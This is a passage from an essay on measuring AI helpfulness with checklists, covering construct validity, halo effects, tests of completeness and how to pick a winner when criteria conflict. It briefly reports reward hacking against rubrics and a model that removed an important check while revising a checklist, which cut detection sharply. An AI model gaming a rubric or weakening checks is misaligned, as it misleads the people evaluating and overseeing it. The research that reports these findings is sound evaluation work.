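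Narrow wording can make scores easier to reproduce. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors each went through the same ten scenarios with doctors and two AI systems. The researchers checked whether the doctors and the two systems ranked in the same order with both actors. Agreement was 0.915 (1 is perfect) for the total score from criteria written for each case, and lower for several broader ratings. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result is plausible because "asked about chest pain" leaves less room for opinion than "communicated well".

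Wording can also be too narrow. For *MedRealMM* (2026), another Chinese medical benchmark, a language model drafted criteria from a real doctor's reply, and physicians then revised or removed those too closely tied to that reply. Otherwise, a model could have lost points for giving equally good advice that the doctor hadn't given.

Finally, the list should include things that must be absent, because one extra sentence can make an answer that contains everything a physician wants dangerous. *MedRealMM* lists content to reward separately from content to penalise, such as invented facts and unsafe advice.

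*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* instead has a model reword each flaw so that meeting the criterion is always good. This changes the score. If "Recommends a dose" at −8 becomes "Does not recommend a dose" at +8, the short answer above gets 23 of 33 points, or 70%, and a blank page gets 24%. Two answers to the same prompt stay in the same order, but the gap between their scores shrinks. The prompt therefore counts for less in an average over many prompts, which could change the ranking of two models.

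### Keeney and Raiffa's tests

Decision analysts met these problems long before language models existed. Keeney and Raiffa, whose condition of preferential independence came up earlier, list five properties that a good set of attributes should have:

- It is complete, so it covers everything important to the decision.
- It is operational, so the people using it understand each attribute and can apply it.
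- It is decomposable, so they can judge a few attributes at a time.
- It is non-redundant, so it doesn't count anything twice.
- It is minimal, so it has as few attributes as the decision allows.

The instructions in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* include rough equivalents of most of these. They ask for an exhaustive list without duplicates whose criteria a judge can apply, but not for a short list. They also call criteria "independent" if no two measure the same thing, which is not enough to make a list decomposable. In the earlier example with invented scores, warmth and accuracy were different things, but whether warmth improved an answer depended on whether the answer was accurate.

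Completeness conflicts with minimality, because there is always another criterion to add. Longer lists take more work to apply and give less weight to the criteria that matter most. In the amoxicillin example, the instruction not to take the drug is worth 10 of 25 points, or 40%. Adding ten minor criteria worth two points each would reduce its share to 22%. An answer with the wrong advice could then outscore a short, correct one by meeting enough of the minor criteria.

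Shortening the list is also risky, as HelpSteer's figures illustrate. Its four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness ratings. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness). Someone who wanted the shortest list that predicts the overall rating could drop the other three attributes and lose only 0.3 percentage points. But if a model then wrote correct answers that nobody could follow, the list would have no criterion for marking them down.

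Writing a new list for each prompt eases the conflict. HealthBench can cover thousands of different requirements this way, while a judge checks only about a dozen for a typical answer. But the definition of a good answer then changes from prompt to prompt, so a model's average score no longer measures a fixed set of properties.

### Parts or symptoms

How much harm an omission does depends on how the criteria relate to the trait. Psychologists and statisticians distinguish two kinds of measurement model. In a *reflective* model, the trait causes the scores, which are symptoms of it:

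score on item = strength of link × trait + error

Mathematical skill, the earlier example of a construct, fits this model, so a test can use a sample of questions. Suppose a test has four parts that measure the skill equally well, and each pair of parts has a correlation of 0.5. The skill then accounts for 80% of the variance in the average score, or 75% if one part is removed. The shorter test is less precise, but it measures the same skill.

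In a *formative* model, the scores make up the trait:

trait = weight 1 × property 1 + weight 2 × property 2 + ...

For example, low rent and enough bedrooms make a flat suitable for a family. Suitability isn't a common cause of the two, and a cheap flat may well have too few bedrooms. If the family forgets about bedrooms, measuring the rent more carefully won't correct the omission.

The same omission can reverse a comparison of models. The scores below are invented, and each property has the same weight:

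| | Accuracy | Clarity | Admits uncertainty | Total | Total without the third property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| Model B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 | 14 |

Helpfulness fits the formative model better. If someone corrects an error in an answer and changes nothing else, the answer normally becomes more helpful. But nobody can make an answer more helpful first and have its accuracy improve as a result.

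The two HelpSteer datasets give some support to this view. The average coherence rating rose from 3.30 in the first to 3.64 in the second, out of a maximum of 4, and its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to stronger models, most of whose answers were coherent. An incoherent answer presumably remained just as useless, but there were fewer of them. So a weak correlation does not prove that a property is unimportant, and a tester who deletes criteria because they correlate weakly with the rest may delete a part of the trait. (The prompts and judges also changed between the two datasets, so the stronger models may not be the whole explanation.)

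By contrast, HUMAINE's pilot found that the ratings within each of its four groups agreed closely with one another, as a reflective model predicts. Their reliability was between 0.89 and 0.97 on a scale that goes up to 1. But the common cause could be the AI model's general ability or the rater's general impression, and neither of these is helpfulness. General ability explains why an incomplete list can correctly rank a very strong model above a very weak one. There is less reason to expect the omitted properties to follow the measured ones when comparing two closely matched models that had different training.

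Many of the parts are themselves reflective, so a tester can measure each of them with a sample of questions. For example, a good sample of factual questions is enough to estimate a model's accuracy. But to measure helpfulness as a whole, the tester has to cover all of its parts, not just a sample of them.

### Construct validity

The psychologist Samuel Messick named two ways in which a test can fail to measure its construct. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out part of the construct, as a helpfulness checklist does if it ignores whether the model admits uncertainty. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores vary because of something outside the construct, as happened when the agents seemed to fail at solving tasks because their output was in the wrong format.

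The same criterion can be relevant to one claim and irrelevant to another. *MedRealMM* gives points for keeping to a length limit because the online health service its cases come from imposes one on its doctors. Brevity is part of a good answer on that service. But if someone used the scores to claim that one model gives better medical advice in general, any difference in scores that came from the length limit would be irrelevant.

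In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well published tests of language models deal with such problems. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 expert reviewers read the 445 that presented a suitable new benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Most of the benchmarks (61.2%) treated what they measured as a composite of several abilities, and Bean and colleagues advise testing each component separately in such cases.

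Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took their questions only from data that was easy to get, another 27.0% did so in part, and just 17.1% used any random sampling. If a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, for example, its numbers will be easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger ones. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to.

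The reviewers had to use judgement. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the errors would have to be very large for the true figure to be a majority rather than 17.1%.

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should work out what a construct means before they write tests for it. A *nomological network* is a map of a construct's expected relations to narrower tasks and to other constructs. In the main example, reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. It should correlate with working memory but have little correlation with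 emotional intelligence. Researchers then build a test for each task, combine the results into a weighted score, and check whether the scores of many models show the expected correlations.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a rival view, that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and that people can usefully describe a model's behaviour without settling that question. Messick's own approach is to ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben finds this sensible but of little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

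The proposal is harder to apply to helpfulness. For reasoning, Freiesleben can borrow a well-tested theory of human abilities, but there is no comparable theory of helpfulness. If helpfulness is formative, the tester also learns little from correlations among its parts, because accuracy and warmth don't have to rise together. A more useful prediction would link the total score to something outside the checklist, for instance that people who get higher-scoring answers finish their tasks more often. Freiesleben acknowledges that if a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the test, the network or both.

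### Whether to use a checklist at all

Supporters of checklists can point out that everyone can see what counts toward the score. A reader who thinks the amoxicillin checklist gives too few points for emergency signs can change the number and recalculate. Dhole and colleagues had language models turn written criteria into short programs. They found that one program listed a maximum of 20 points although its positive parts added up to 19, an error nobody could find in an overall verdict.

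Checklists also give developers more information to use in training. Shan and Shao mention a method by Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) that writes a checklist for each prompt, adds up the weighted scores and uses them to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A version of Llama 2 trained with HelpSteer's ratings scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4. A version trained on ordinary preferences between answers scored 7.21 and needed over four times as much computing.

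It is hard to say how much of such a gain comes from splitting up the trait. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B picked the better of two answers on a standard test 88.8% of the time when trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, and 73.9% when trained on a well-known set of plain preferences. But it scored only 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer ratings, which had the same attributes. HelpSteer2 used better answers and had at least three judges rate each one instead of a single judge, and those changes probably mattered more than the checklist.

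Holists, who prefer an overall verdict, argue that no checklist can be complete. Wang and colleagues call their attributes "not exhaustive", and Petrova and colleagues name creativity, humour and empathy as qualities that HUMAINE may not cover. Adding these qualities to every checklist wouldn't solve the problem, because humour can improve a story but ruin a business letter.

Holists also argue that the parts of an answer affect one another. Suppose the model had told the user with the penicillin allergy, "Yes, you can take it. Tell your dentist about the allergy, and get emergency help if your throat swells." By the checklist above, this dangerous answer earns 10 points for its last sentence and scores 40%, the same as the correct answer "No, don't take it." The advice about the dentist and the emergency signs is worth much less when the main instruction is wrong, but a sum of points can't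 reflect that.

A checklist's rules can cover some of these interactions. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) lists failures that force the lowest score no matter how good the rest of the conversation was, and the programs in Dhole and colleagues can apply different criteria if the user mentions an allergy. Such rules answer the objection only for interactions that the checklist's writer anticipated.

HUMAINE's participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10% of the time. Holists could take this as a sign that people respond to something the criteria miss, but the same pattern would appear if several differences, each too small to decide its own criterion, added up to a clear preference. Besides, few everyday conversations test a model's ethics, as Petrova and colleagues note.

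Dhole and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, using pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. GPT-5.5, given no criteria, picked the better answer in 64% of HealthBench pairs and 79% of HelpSteer pairs. The smaller model Qwen3-30B, given written criteria, did so in 52% and 62%. Because the judge and the method both changed, the comparison can't show which method is better. The criteria were also one-sentence definitions applied to the whole dataset, rather than the detailed lists that HealthBench's physicians wrote for each conversation.

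Checklists are easiest to justify when experts can say in advance what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, as they can for a question about a drug allergy. They are hardest to justify for something like a letter of condolence, which can include every recommended element and still sound cold. For most comparisons of helpfulness, it makes sense to collect both checklist ratings and an overall verdict, as HelpSteer and HUMAINE do. It also makes sense to ask for the overall verdict before showing judges the criteria, so that the list doesn't influence what they look for.

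## Testing whether the checklist is complete

A tester who has checklist scores and overall verdicts for the same answers can look for signs that the checklist leaves something out. The simplest method is to check whether the scores and verdicts agree. The tester can also examine pairs of answers that tie on every criterion, delete a criterion to see whether the results change, and add criteria until new ones no longer improve predictions of the verdicts.

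### Comparing the checklist with overall verdicts

If a checklist covers everything judges care about, the answer that does better on it should usually win the overall verdict. To test this without weighting the criteria, the tester can use only pairs in which one answer dominates, meaning it wins at least one criterion and loses none. If judges often prefer the other answer, either the scores are wrong or the judges care about something the checklist omits.

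In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on HUMAINE, whose participants pick a winner on each of four criteria and an overall winner. One model dominated the other in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Participants also named an overall winner in 22,437 of those, and they chose the dominated model in only 196 (0.87%).

This evidence for the four criteria is weaker than it looks, because the figure leaves out 1,295 comparisons in which one model had dominance and the participant called the overall result a tie. Counting those as disagreements raises the rate to 6.3%. Dominance is also a lenient test, because an omitted dimension can reverse the overall result only if it outweighs every criterion that favours the dominant model. An omitted dimension has more influence in the remaining 22% of comparisons, where the criteria conflict or all tie.

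A more worrying result in the same paper comes from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons in which four people judged each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues used dominance to predict a rater's overall preference, once from that rater's own criterion scores and once from the average of the other three raters' scores. On the 2,707 comparisons where both methods gave a prediction and the rater had an overall preference, predictions from the rater's own scores were wrong 16 times (0.59%), and predictions from the other raters' scores were wrong 780 times (28.8%).

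Averaging did not cause the gap. On 2,175 comparisons, a single other rater's scores gave the wrong winner 29.9% of the time, while the rater's own scores did so 0.55% of the time. Of the 80 raters studied, 73 had a lower error rate with their own scores, and the other seven had the same rate with both.

It matters whose criterion scores the tester uses, which suggests that the scores reflect the raters as well as the answers. One explanation for the gap is that people honestly disagree about which answer is more truthful or more helpful, and their overall preferences follow from those views. Another is that raters decide which answer they like and then score the criteria to match. In either case, MultiPref's first criterion makes it easy for a rater's scores to agree closely with their overall preference, because "more helpful" is nearly the same question as "better overall".

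### Scores that follow the overall impression

The second explanation is the *halo effect*, which psychologists have studied since Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. A rater's general impression influences the scores they give for specific qualities. Someone who enjoys a friendly answer may also give it a higher mark for reasoning. The reasoning score then partly reflects friendliness, so a checklist that omits friendliness can still predict the overall verdict. A tester would therefore see close agreement whether the checklist was complete or was incomplete but scored under a strong halo effect.

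Correlated scores don't prove a halo, because good qualities often occur together. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, distinguishes a valid part of the halo from an invalid part and warns that removing all of it can make ratings worse. In its example of the invalid part, people who rated photographs of university students expected the attractive ones to do better academically, but attractiveness had no such correlation with the students' actual results.

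*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to separate halo from real differences between essays. Model judges' marks for different traits correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, which the study attributes mostly to real differences. To remove these, it subtracted the mark that a statistical model predicted for each trait and correlated what was left. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 across 12 model judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human markers had almost none on one set of essays (0.00 to 0.07) and about as much as the average model on another. Halo is therefore avoidable on at least some tasks, and replacing people with models doesn't remove it.

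Judges can score one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method, partly to avoid halo. Judges who give an overall verdict before seeing the criteria, as advised earlier, may then score the criteria to match that verdict. Having different people give the verdict and score the criteria is safer, though both can still favor a friendly tone.

The tester can check for a halo effect directly by rewriting answers to be warmer while keeping the facts the same. If the accuracy scores go up, warmth has affected them.

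In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of comparison, within one judge and between two. They collected 413 questions about running a business in Europe, such as how to handle a works council, and had two experts independently assess six models' answers to each. Each expert ranked the six answers, marked them against a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements written for that question, and scored them on five general attributes, such as reasoning and communication.

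Arnal and colleagues compare the resulting rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.67 means that two rankings agree on about 84% of pairs, and a correlation of 0.34 means they agree on 67%.

| | Same expert's own ranking | Same method, other expert |
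|---|---|---|
| Ranking | – | 0.34 |
| Question checklist | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Five general attributes | 0.77 | 0.35 |

An expert's checklist predicts that expert's own ranking fairly well, but a second expert's ranking often differs. As with MultiPref, a good match within one person is weak evidence that the list would satisfy anyone else. The general attributes match the expert's own ranking more closely than the checklist does, but carry over less well to the other expert. We would expect this if broad labels leave more room for the overall impression, but the attributes may also cover more of what each expert cares about.

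The checklist may omit something that the experts valued. Claude Fable 5 met 61.9% of the requirements and GPT-5.5 met 58.4%, yet the experts ranked Fable 5 first more than twice as often (49.5% against 22.5%). Counting first places exaggerates small leads, so this gap alone doesn't show that the checklist is incomplete. But GPT-5.5 also received relatively poor scores for communication, which a list of required content may not capture. The question writers had also revised their questions and checklists, about 30 times on average, until an older model met no more than 60% of the requirements. This process favours requirements that models miss, which aren't necessarily those that matter most to readers.

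### Pairs that tie on every criterion

If two answers get identical scores on every criterion, a complete checklist gives judges no reason to prefer either. Suppose Models A and B tie on every criterion for 400 prompts. Judges see each pair in random order, have to choose one answer, and choose Model A's 260 times. With no preference, they would choose it about 200 times, and

standard error = √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10

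The result is (260 − 200) / 10 = 6 standard errors from an even split, so chance is an implausible explanation. Judges prefer something about Model A's answers that the scores don't measure.

That something may be a difference the scores are too coarse to show, rather than a missing criterion. If judges use whole numbers from 1 to 5, two answers can both get a 4 although one is noticeably clearer. A pass mark can hide differences too. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer help beyond what the user asked for, raters compared a model's ordinary answers with answers it wrote when it could see the criteria. Even where the ordinary answer had passed, raters preferred the other one 70.3% of the time.

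Finer scores help, but they produce few exact ties, so the tester has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) sets this threshold so that the automatic scores tie as often as human judges declare ties. That is sensible for comparing automatic scores with human ones, but a narrower threshold is safer for a completeness test, because a wide one treats real differences on the checklist as ties.

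Scoring errors can also produce the preference. Suppose judges care only about accuracy, and Model A is right on 90% of prompts and Model B on 60%. Suppose also that each answer's accuracy score has a 20% chance of being wrong. In many of the pairs that tie on the score, Model A will have been right and Model B wrong. If the overall judges recognise the correct answer and otherwise choose at random, they will choose Model A in 59% of tied pairs, or 236 of 400. That is 3.6 standard errors from an even split, even though the checklist omits nothing. Scoring every answer again independently, and keeping only the pairs that tie both times, would lower the figure to 55%. Errors of this size therefore explain only part of the 260.

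A criterion may also combine things that judges weigh differently. HelpSteer's "correctness", for example, covers both errors and omissions. One answer can get a 3 because it leaves out a detail and another because it states something false, and most judges will prefer the first. The criterion should then be split, rather than a new quality sought.

An even split wouldn't prove that the checklist is complete. If judges care about warmth and each model gives the warmer answer on half of the 400 prompts, they will choose each model 200 times. To detect this, the tester can show every pair of answers to two judges separately. Judges who choose at random will agree on about half of the pairs. If the two judges agree on 320 of the 400, they are responding to something in the answers, even though neither model gains from it overall.

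In HUMAINE, a rough real example, the counts in Pan and colleagues imply that neither model won more of the four criteria than the other in 3,715 comparisons. These include every pair that tied on all four criteria and pairs that split evenly, such as two against two. Participants still chose an overall winner in 1,681 of them (45%). Some of those participants must have given one criterion more weight, but anyone who chose a winner after a tie on all four either had a reason that the criterion choices did not record or was guessing.

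A single tied pair can suggest what a checklist is missing, but it is easy to misread. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which tests new criteria before adding them, uses a multiple-choice question about which number is prime. The checklist contains only "Selects (C) 29". Two answers both select 29, so they tie, but a judge prefers the one that justifies its choice in two steps to the one that gives no justification. A proposed criterion, "uses two separate reasoning steps", would explain the preference. To test it, the paper compares an answer that justifies the choice in one step with a version that splits the same justification in two. The judge finds them equally good, so the method rejects the criterion. The checklist was missing a criterion for justifying the choice, not one for the number of steps.

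### Deleting a criterion on purpose

A test that finds no gap in the checklist may be too weak to find one. To check, the tester can remove a criterion that certainly matters, such as accuracy, and repeat the test with the shorter checklist. If judges still split evenly on the tied pairs, the test can't detect that accuracy is missing, so its earlier result is little evidence that the full checklist is complete.

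*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides data on the effect of missing criteria. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. For each prompt, people who had not seen the answers wrote between 2 and 10 yes-or-no criteria, which model judges then used to choose the better answer. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human preference 75.4% of the time when it had two of the human criteria, chosen at random, and 85.3% when it had up to eight. GPT-4o-mini went from 64.5% to 72.7%. So the benchmark detects missing criteria on average, but random deletion can't show whether it would detect the loss of any particular one.

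Checklists written by the models themselves did much worse. With the same judge model, replacing a model-written checklist with the human one raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points. GPT-5.1's accuracy, for instance, rose from 54.6% to 82.9%. Five methods of generating checklists recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched none of the human ones.

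One prompt asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written checklist rewards an answer that asks for the rate, but the model-written one checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which tested a different method on the same benchmark, found a similar omission. When a user pasted in 29 unlabelled numbers, the method ranked a confident but doubtful calculation above a clarifying question.

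The human lists aren't a perfect standard. A model-written criterion can be reasonable without matching any of theirs, and even with the human criteria, the judges disagreed with the human preference about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous preferences and to judges who misapply correct criteria. In one of their examples, about drinking enough water, both answers met every item and the judge chose one for following healthier hydration practices, which the list didn't mention. They count this as a failure in applying the checklist, but it could equally mean that the checklist was incomplete. The 22-to-28-point difference is also probably larger than it would be for ordinary pairs, because the researchers deliberately chose misleading ones.

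To find out what each individual criterion contributes, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, borrow the Shapley value from game theory. It gives each member of a team the average of what they add to the result, taken over every order in which the members could join. Here the members are the yes-or-no checks on a list, and an answer passes only if it passes all of them. If checks join in a random order, the first one that the answer fails changes the verdict from pass to fail. Each failed check is equally likely to be first, so

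credit for each failed check = 1 / number of checks the answer fails

A check earns credit when the answer is really flawed and blame when it is correct. The paper gives this example with four checks:

| Answer | Really | Checks it fails | Each check receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | 1 credit |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | 1/2 credit |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | 1/3 credit |
| 4 | Correct | D | 1 blame |

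Deleting A would let the first answer pass, so a deletion test would show that A is needed. Deleting only B would change nothing, because A, C or D catches the same answers. Deleting only C would also change nothing. But deleting B, C and D together would let the third answer pass. A tester who deletes one criterion at a time can therefore conclude that each of several criteria is unnecessary when the checklist needs at least one of them.

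Asgari and colleagues also report an important deletion that an ordinary test would have missed. In their main experiment, a model judge marks security reports on simulated computer systems with planted weaknesses. One checklist included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. When the researchers asked Claude Opus to improve the checklist, it removed this question for nearly every system, and in one note called it vague. Before the change, the checklist caught all the reports that omitted a weakness nobody had planned for. After four rounds of revision, it caught 25.0% of them in one run and 8.3% in another. It still caught all 60 of the planted flaws it had caught before, so a tester who had only those flaws would have seen no change.

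A check that gets no credit may be useless, or the test set may contain no answer with the fault it tests for. The same applies to whole dimensions, since deleting politeness from the checklist changes nothing if every answer in the test is polite.

### Adding criteria until predictions stop improving

The tester can also predict overall verdicts from the criterion scores, then add a criterion and check whether the predictions improve. They have to check this on answers they didn't use to fit the weights, because even a worthless criterion will seem to help a little on the same answers.

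When the predictions stop improving, the tester still has to decide whether anything is left to predict. HelpSteer2's attributes leave 27% of the variance in helpfulness unexplained, but part of that is disagreement between judges, which no criterion could explain. Suppose two judges' helpfulness ratings of the same answers have a correlation of 0.8, and assume, as is usual, that each rating is a shared opinion plus random error. Other people's criterion scores can then explain at most 80% of the variance, so omitted dimensions, scoring errors and a badly chosen formula would account for only 7 of the 27 points. Criterion scores from the same judge can exceed 80%, because that judge's mood and tastes affect both the criterion scores and the helpfulness rating. A result above the limit therefore suggests a halo effect or strong personal views rather than an excellent checklist.

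In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large scale, but compared their checklists with experts' checklists rather than with overall verdicts. A language model wrote a checklist for each task and extended it in steps. After each step, the researchers used the checklist to rank answers from eight models and calculated the rank correlation between the result and the ranking from the experts' checklist, averaged over four benchmarks.

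| Step | Rank correlation | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Best first draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Add criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Add requirements in the prompt that the list missed | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Add faults found in deliberately bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Add omissions found in answers written to satisfy the list | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Remove misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

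The first two additions brought no improvement, but the next brought the largest gain of any step. A tester who stopped after the first two would have wrongly concluded that the list could not be improved. The earlier ideas had all come from the same model reading the same prompt, while the later ones came from looking at faulty answers. A plateau therefore shows that one source of ideas has run out, not that the list is complete. Repeating the additions and removals raised the correlation by another 5.1%, to 0.428, after a gain of 11.9% in the first round. The gains were shrinking, but agreement with experts was still far from perfect.

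Extra criteria can also make a checklist worse. Asgari and colleagues tested a judge with two, four and six of their hand-written checks. It caught 52.1%, 74.0% and 100% of the flawed reports, respectively, and passed 95.8% of the correct ones each time. With twelve checks written by a model, the judge also caught every flawed report but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. Nearly all the checks that failed correct reports required something the task had not asked for, such as recommending a fix.

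Across these experiments, changing the content of the checks moved the pass rate for correct reports from 2% to 100%, while changing the judge model usually moved it by only a few points. The number of checks mattered mainly because of what the added checks required. On RAGTruth, a public set of answers based on source documents, going from three general checks to ten lowered the share of faithful answers that passed from 77.5% to 41.2%, but raised the share of unfaithful answers caught only from 92.5% to 95.0%. Small error rates compound when an answer has to pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, independently of the others, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of correct answers will pass.

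A tester who looks only at overall accuracy can miss that a checklist rejects good answers. One model-written checklist passed just 5.6% of correct reports, but it would be 89% accurate on a test set in which nine reports in ten are flawed. If most answers in the test set are bad, adding criteria to such a list could seem to improve its predictions. The tester should separately track how often the checklist passes good answers and how often it rejects bad ones, or use a test set with equal numbers of each.

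### Gaps that no judge notices

These tests can detect a missing quality only if the people or models giving the overall verdicts notice it. If they overlook it, as the checklist's writer did, the checklist will match their verdicts, the tied pairs will split evenly, and adding criteria will not improve the predictions.

Asgari and colleagues produced this situation with models when they tried to repair the checklist that passed 5.6% of correct reports. They had one model write test reports and label each with the verdict it should receive. A judge model then applied the checklist to these reports, and the first model revised the checklist wherever the judge's verdicts differed from the labels. The verdicts matched the labels on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, yet after three rounds the checklist still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The first model had put recommendations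 into every report it labeled as passing, so no test report could show that recommendations were unnecessary. A single revision based on 36 independently labeled reports raised the pass rate for correct reports to more than 80%.

People can share a blind spot too. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly but rated too leniently and showed halo effects. The review concludes that high agreement may reflect a shared bias. Adding more judges of the same sort would make such a result more precise but no more accurate.

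A clean result also applies only to the kinds of answers tested. Models trained to satisfy a checklist may write answers that are good only in the ways it rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, after such training, judges without the checklist saw an improvement only in completeness.

These tests can therefore reveal gaps in a checklist but can't prove that it is complete. Suppose a model's advice on medicines never mentions that grapefruit juice can interfere with some of them. If neither the checklist's writer nor any of the judges knows this, the checklist could pass all four tests. A pharmacist reading the same answers might notice the omission at once but still overlook something else.

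## Choosing a winner when the criteria conflict

A checklist can cover every quality that matters to users and still not settle which of two answers is better. If one answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion, the choice is easy. Otherwise, each answer is better on at least one criterion, and someone has to decide how to weigh the criteria. Many checklists don't include a rule for doing so.

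Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The checklist has four pass-or-fail criteria:

| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
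| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Winner | | | A, 0.70 to 0.30 | B, 0.70 to 0.30 |

The checklist gives no reason to prefer either set of weights. A new student may want to know the options, while someone late for a lecture wants a quick recommendation.

People weigh criteria differently. In MultiPref, Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs of answers where four raters agreed on which answer was better on each criterion, but different criteria favored different answers. On seven of these pairs, some raters preferred one answer overall and some preferred the other. On four of the seven, even raters who gave identical criterion scores disagreed about which answer was better overall. Raters made no opposing overall choices on the 50 pairs where they agreed that the criteria did not conflict.

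### Checking every allowed weighting

Testers often can't justify one exact set of weights, but they may be able to justify a range. They can then use a method that Pan and colleagues adapt from decision analysis:

1. State which weights are allowed, for example that every criterion counts for between 20% and 40% of the total.
2. Find the smallest and largest values that A's score minus B's score can take under those weights.
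3. Declare A the winner if both values are positive and B the winner if both are negative. Otherwise, declare no winner.

In the travel example, suppose the tester allows both sets of weights and everything between them. The difference then ranges from −0.40 to 0.40, so neither model wins.

HUMAINE's four criteria give a case that is easy to work out by hand. Suppose Model A wins on task performance, communication style and fluidity, while Model B wins on trust. Each win counts as 1 for the winner. If trust has weight *w*, the other three criteria share the remaining 1 − *w*, and

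difference = (1 − *w*) − *w* = 1 − 2*w*

If every weight must lie between 0.20 and 0.40, the difference ranges from 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 to 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so Model A wins under every allowed weighting. If the tester raises the maximum weight for trust to 0.55, the smallest difference becomes 1 − 1.10 = −0.10, and neither model wins under every allowed weighting.

Now suppose Model A wins two criteria, Model B wins one, and they tie on the fourth. With weights between 0.20 and 0.40, Model A's smallest possible lead is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0. At least one allowed weighting makes the models equal, so the tester again declares no winner.

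Narrowing the range of weights can settle more pairs, but it can't change a winner that the tester has already declared. Testers can therefore safely start with a wide range and narrow it only where they have a reason to. The method assumes that the weighted scores on each criterion can simply be added up, so it can't handle a case like the earlier one, in which warmth helped accurate answers and hurt inaccurate ones.

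### Judges that supply their own rule

Judges often pick a winner without saying how they weighed the criteria. Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to measure how often model judges do this. A program generated simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, along with pairs of answers it could check on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. One task asks whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers are right, but one exceeds the word limit with filler and the other leaves out a required fact.

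The 4,200 pairs include 1,345 conflicts like this one. The rest are controls, in which one answer dominates (2,566 pairs) or the two tie on everything (289 pairs). Under the instructions, judges could pick a winner only if it dominated and had to label every conflict "underdetermined". They could not use weights, priorities or majority votes. To rule out reading errors, the main test replaced the answers with a list showing which one had won each criterion.

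Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, took this test with reasoning turned off. All six got every control right, yet they picked winners in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. Some of these choices depended on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the two answers, GLM-4-9B, the worst of the six, picked the first one in both orders on 766 pairs. But across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all of them favored the answer that had won more criteria, although the models had been told not to decide by majority.

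Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. In a second test, three models judged every possible combination of wins, losses and ties on five criteria, in several formats. With reasoning on, they picked a winner in 2 of 9,720 conflict judgments, compared with 2,075 with reasoning off. They also got all 3,402 controls right, so they weren't answering "underdetermined" every time. In one of the two errors, the model acknowledged a four-to-one conflict but still sided with the majority.

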